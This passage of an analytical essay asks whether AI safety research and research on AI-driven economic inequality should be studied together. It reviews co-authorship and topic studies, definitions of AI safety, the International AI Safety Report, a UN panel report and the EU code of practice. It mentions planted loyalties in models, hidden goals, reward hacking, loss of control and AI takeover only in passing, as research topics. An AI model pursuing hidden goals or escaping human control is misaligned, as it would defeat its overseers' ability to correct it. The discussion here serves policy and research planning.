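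| Shared work | Whom does AI serve, and who has it first? | Planted loyalties, internal-use records and refusal tests | Safety researchers, lawyers, economists | Before AI runs armies, agencies or laboratories |

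## Should the two be studied together?

Most research on inequality and most research on catastrophe can continue separately, because the two need different skills and evidence. Researchers from both fields need to work together on a few questions, such as who should control the most capable models, but very little such work exists. Even researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics, who all study AI systems, mostly ignore each other.

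### How separate are the fields?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". The search also caught many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to pick out the 6,442 that were mainly about either field.

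Papers with only safety terms were classified as pure safety, those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5 percent as mixed. Authors were classified the same way, based on the terms in all their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field, compared with about half expected from random pairing.

The real separation is probably smaller than the overall figure of 83.1 percent suggests. Co-authors share their paper's terms, so working together makes their labels more alike. Just over half of the 4,564 authors were mixed, and it isn't clear how they entered the calculation. Safety researchers had 73.5 percent of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers had 68.2 percent. These figures give exactly 83.1 percent overall if there are only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem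 to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people connect the two fields. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 percent of the connections to 5 percent of papers, but their detailed results concern authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appear on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so this concentration has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

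Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no comparable conference of its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model then rated each paper from 1 to 4 on two questions: how directly it engages with the other field's positions, and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes of engagement:

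| Mode | Engagement with the other field | Combination of ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4 percent of the total, excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. In compartmentalized coexistence, researchers put both sets of concerns side by side but avoid the disagreements between them. One team might handle fairness and another alignment without asking how the two interact. Critical bridging means examining the disagreements while working on a shared problem. Radical confrontation, which means trying to discredit the other side, is rare but more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers.

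Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their ratings can't show that anyone refused. A paper on detecting faulty sensor readings, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial bias. The ratings are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 of them, agreement was fairly low until they read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgments.

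Both studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, so they are only indirect evidence about research on economic inequality. Roytburg and Miller's ethics terms include "job automation" and "economic displacement", but nothing about wealth, inheritance or taxes. Neither study searched economics journals, so safety researchers and economists could be closer or further apart than these figures suggest. Some people already work on both subjects, such as Jones, who modelled economic growth and extinction risk together.

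### The case for joint study

The same AI systems could take people's jobs and escape human control, and a policy against one danger can worsen the other. For example, restricting access to a model to prevent catastrophe can increase inequality by helping the companies that keep access. Similar conflicts already occur on a smaller scale. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model's predictions more biased against marginalized groups. They recommend systematically studying how safeguards from each field interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

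Research on both concerns also requires information that companies keep private, such as how they use unreleased models, and one joint request could be more efficient than two separate ones. The headline experiments suggest that talk of extinction doesn't make the public care less about present harms. If so, the fields have less reason to treat each other as rivals.

Some problems may get little attention because they fall between the two fields. In the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, only safety researchers try to imagine society after artificial general intelligence arrives, while ethics researchers pay much more attention to AI's current effects on workers. The question of who will own the machines after full automation belongs partly to each field, but ethics researchers may find it too speculative and safety researchers may think economists should answer it.

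Another neglected problem arises when many organizations rely on the same AI. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30 percent of good applicants. If they decide independently, all ten will reject only about one good applicant in 170,000. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, all ten will reject the same 30 percent. An attacker who found a security flaw in that model could also attack all ten employers. Of the 163 papers in the three rarer modes, only six deal with the collective safety of many AI systems.

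In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want much closer integration of the two. They define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from developing or using AI. By this definition, someone studying how automation worsens economic inequality is doing AI safety research just as much as someone trying to prevent bioterrorism. They reject definitions that restrict the field to future catastrophes or to engineering methods.

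One of their arguments is that the different harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training text contained both. Much ordinary safety research, such as work on making models reliable, applies to small harms as well as large ones. A definition based on catastrophe would exclude some of this research, or force researchers to claim that their experiments on current models will help with future ones.

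Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the definition of "AI safety" affects who gets money and influence. If it means preventing catastrophe, legislators who want safety advice may not consult people who study wages or discrimination, and companies can advertise their concern for safety while resisting rules about present harms. They therefore want researchers who study present harms and those who study catastrophe to publish in the same places. They also think that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that safety funders should be open to work with no explicit connection to catastrophe.

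One worry is that research on catastrophe would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other research. That is right in principle, but funders would have to compare very different kinds of evidence. They can check whether a new method reduced discrimination in hiring last year, but not whether an alignment project lowered the chance of an AI takeover from 3 to 2 percent. A committee that prefers measurable results might neglect the alignment project even if it was more valuable. Research on hereditary ownership would have the same disadvantage, since nobody can yet observe what people will inherit in 2080.

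The definition is also not entirely clear about inequality. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count economic harms and the private concentration of power as safety topics, but they also say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times richer, but a few families own nearly everything and nobody else can ever join them. Whether this harms the other families depends on what it is compared with. A researcher who objects to it only because it is unjust might not be doing AI safety research under this definition.

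### The case for separate study

Researchers in the two fields have learned to trust different kinds of evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety's early focus to alignment, which researchers often expressed mathematically, and to arguments about existential risk. AI ethics came from an older tradition of studying technology's effects on society, and grew when AI systems began to cause visible harm. Economists who study inequality have a third kind of training, and few economists or safety researchers could both test a model for hidden goals and estimate who really pays a tax on capital.

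Specialists often gain little from working together. About a fifth of the papers that don't engage with the other field deal with robustness, which includes making models resist attacks and cope with unusual inputs, but none of the 59 that bridge the fields do. The bridging papers are mostly about values and governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the gap partly as an opportunity for more joint work, but it may also exist because much engineering doesn't need the other field.

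A broad label can hide neglect of the hardest problems. A foundation might spend $100 million on "AI safety" one year, including $30 million on aligning superhuman AI and $5 million on the question of who will own it. If it spends $150 million the next year, but only $25 million on alignment and $3 million on ownership, it can truthfully announce a 50 percent increase in safety spending even though both problems received less money. Publishing a figure for each problem would expose the cuts, but funders would have to agree on the categories.

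Separate groups are also more likely to notice each other's mistakes. If two independent teams each have a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in a policy, the chance that both miss it is 4 percent. If they share assumptions, it could be close to 20 percent. Lazar and colleagues were writing as outsiders when they objected that the industry leaders who warned about extinction were well placed to gain power from AI. A critic who needed those leaders' approval for grants or jobs might have kept quiet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can be useful for this reason, and that forcing the fields together could weaken independent lines of research.

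Politics is another reason for caution, because people who agree about dangerous models may disagree sharply about redistribution. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators support compulsory safety tests, and 45 support a higher tax on capital. If legislators vote only for bills they fully support, a bill containing both measures would get at most 45 votes and fail, while a separate bill on tests would pass. Similarly, if a research organization such as METR campaigned for a wealth tax, opponents of the tax might start to distrust its assessments of Anthropic's models.

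A combined programme could also attract support. A union that cares mainly about jobs might back safety tests in return for help for displaced workers. The Pro-Human AI Declaration united people as different as Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon behind both safety and shared prosperity, although agreement on a particular tax rate would have been harder to reach. The political objection therefore applies more to putting both policies in one law than to studying them together, since an economist can help assess a safety rule that includes no tax.

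### What official reports cover

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both concerns but gives inequality little space. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the new one concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. It has separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and labour markets. Inequality has a five-sentence passage under its own heading in the labour markets section. The passage warns that AI could shift income from workers to shareholders, and that automation at home could give companies less reason to buy services from abroad. It doesn't discuss whether the resulting inequality could become permanent.

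The report's senior advisers had very different views. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Arvind Narayanan, who had criticized that statement, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They did not have to agree on which risk mattered most to advise on the same document.

The writers narrowed the international report's scope partly because a new United Nations body would cover wider subjects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. One of the report's seven domains is economic effects, another includes security, and a third includes human rights and democracy. Bengio leads the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two projects can divide the work and stay in contact. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned that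 science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel added that countries' joint decisions would help determine whether people share AI's benefits fairly.

Readers may still hear about only one of the concerns. Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) mentions both in its headline, but The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) mentions only catastrophe.

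### The EU code and company frameworks

The European Union's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they are following the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

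Developers must also look for other "systemic" risks. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power. Appendix 1 as a whole, which sets out the kinds of risk the chapter covers, does not mention inequality. A company could consider inequality under either of those two examples, but would have to treat it as systemic only if the risk were specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affected the EU market and could spread widely. Job losses caused by an older, cheaper model would fail the first condition. But the code treats harm that is hard to reverse as more likely to be systemic, which would strengthen the case for including hereditary inequality.

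People disagreed about this scope during the drafting of the code. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen, argued that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its developer should assess any such risk to fundamental rights or society as a whole. It objected to narrowing the list further by severity. The experts who led the drafting instead wanted the obligations to apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI's capabilities, according to a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

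The code's narrower scope fits its tools. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is long enough for most tests of a model, and it gives a company 10 days to report a death after learning that its model was involved. Inequality builds up over years and seldom involves an incident that anyone could report. A company can test whether its model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, but it can't run a similar test for how much the model will raise a country's Gini coefficient, because that depends on who owns shares, which jobs people do and how the government taxes them. The same model could widen the gap between rich and poor in one country and narrow it in another. Leaving inequality out of the four compulsory risks is therefore defensible, but only if some other institution is responsible for it.

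AI companies' own safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous models, have a similar focus. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the EU code with the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies' frameworks concentrated on severe dangers such as biological weapons, not on the distribution of income or wealth. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, is written for a developer trying to address "potential catastrophic risks". A company that copied the template would also copy the code's priorities. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the 2025 versions may be out of date.

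### One field, joint projects or full separation?

A merged field would make it easier for researchers to meet and for legislators to find advice on both concerns. The main danger is that the smaller group would lose influence. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 1,000 people worked on catastrophe and 50 on inequality. If a merged field chose three of them at random to judge each grant application, 86 percent of panels would have nobody who worked on inequality. If AI safety merged with economics instead, safety researchers would be the small minority. Quotas for reviewers and funding could protect either group but would recreate much of the separation the merger was supposed to end.

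Merging institutions doesn't guarantee that people will work together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists to bring the two fields together, but Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers still tends to put them in separate tracks. They want conferences to have joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. The requirement might start useful partnerships, but researchers could also meet it by adding a colleague's name to a finished paper.

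Full separation protects expertise, needs no new institutions, and works well for questions that one field can answer alone, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or whether employers are hiring fewer graduates. It works badly when one decision affects both dangers. Suppose safety researchers persuade a government to license only three AI developers, and economists begin to study the effects five years later. By then the developers may be rich enough to prevent any change to the rules. An economist on the original team could have suggested price limits or public ownership of some shares before the government issued the licences.

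Keeping the fields separate but running joint projects would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for this limited kind of cooperation, in which researchers work on shared problems. They leave open whether the two communities or their moral views can or should come together. Joint projects would take a modest amount of time from each field's own work. If 20 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on them, the two fields together would lose the equivalent of two full-time people.

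Joint projects can fail when each side writes its own chapter and nobody compares them. To avoid this, a project should start with a decision that neither side can assess alone. If the decision is whether to restrict access to a powerful model, security researchers could estimate how many attacks the restriction would prevent, and economists could estimate how much it would help the companies that kept access. Each group should publish its estimate before seeing the other's, so that neither adjusts its answer to please the other. They could then look for a version of the policy that prevents attacks while limiting the advantage to those companies, such as a restriction that expires once defenders have fixed the flaws the model can exploit.

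Funders should pay for projects that study both inequality and catastrophe from a separate budget, and keep reporting what they spend on each field. Otherwise a foundation could cut its inequality research, add one economist to a large safety project, and say it supports both.
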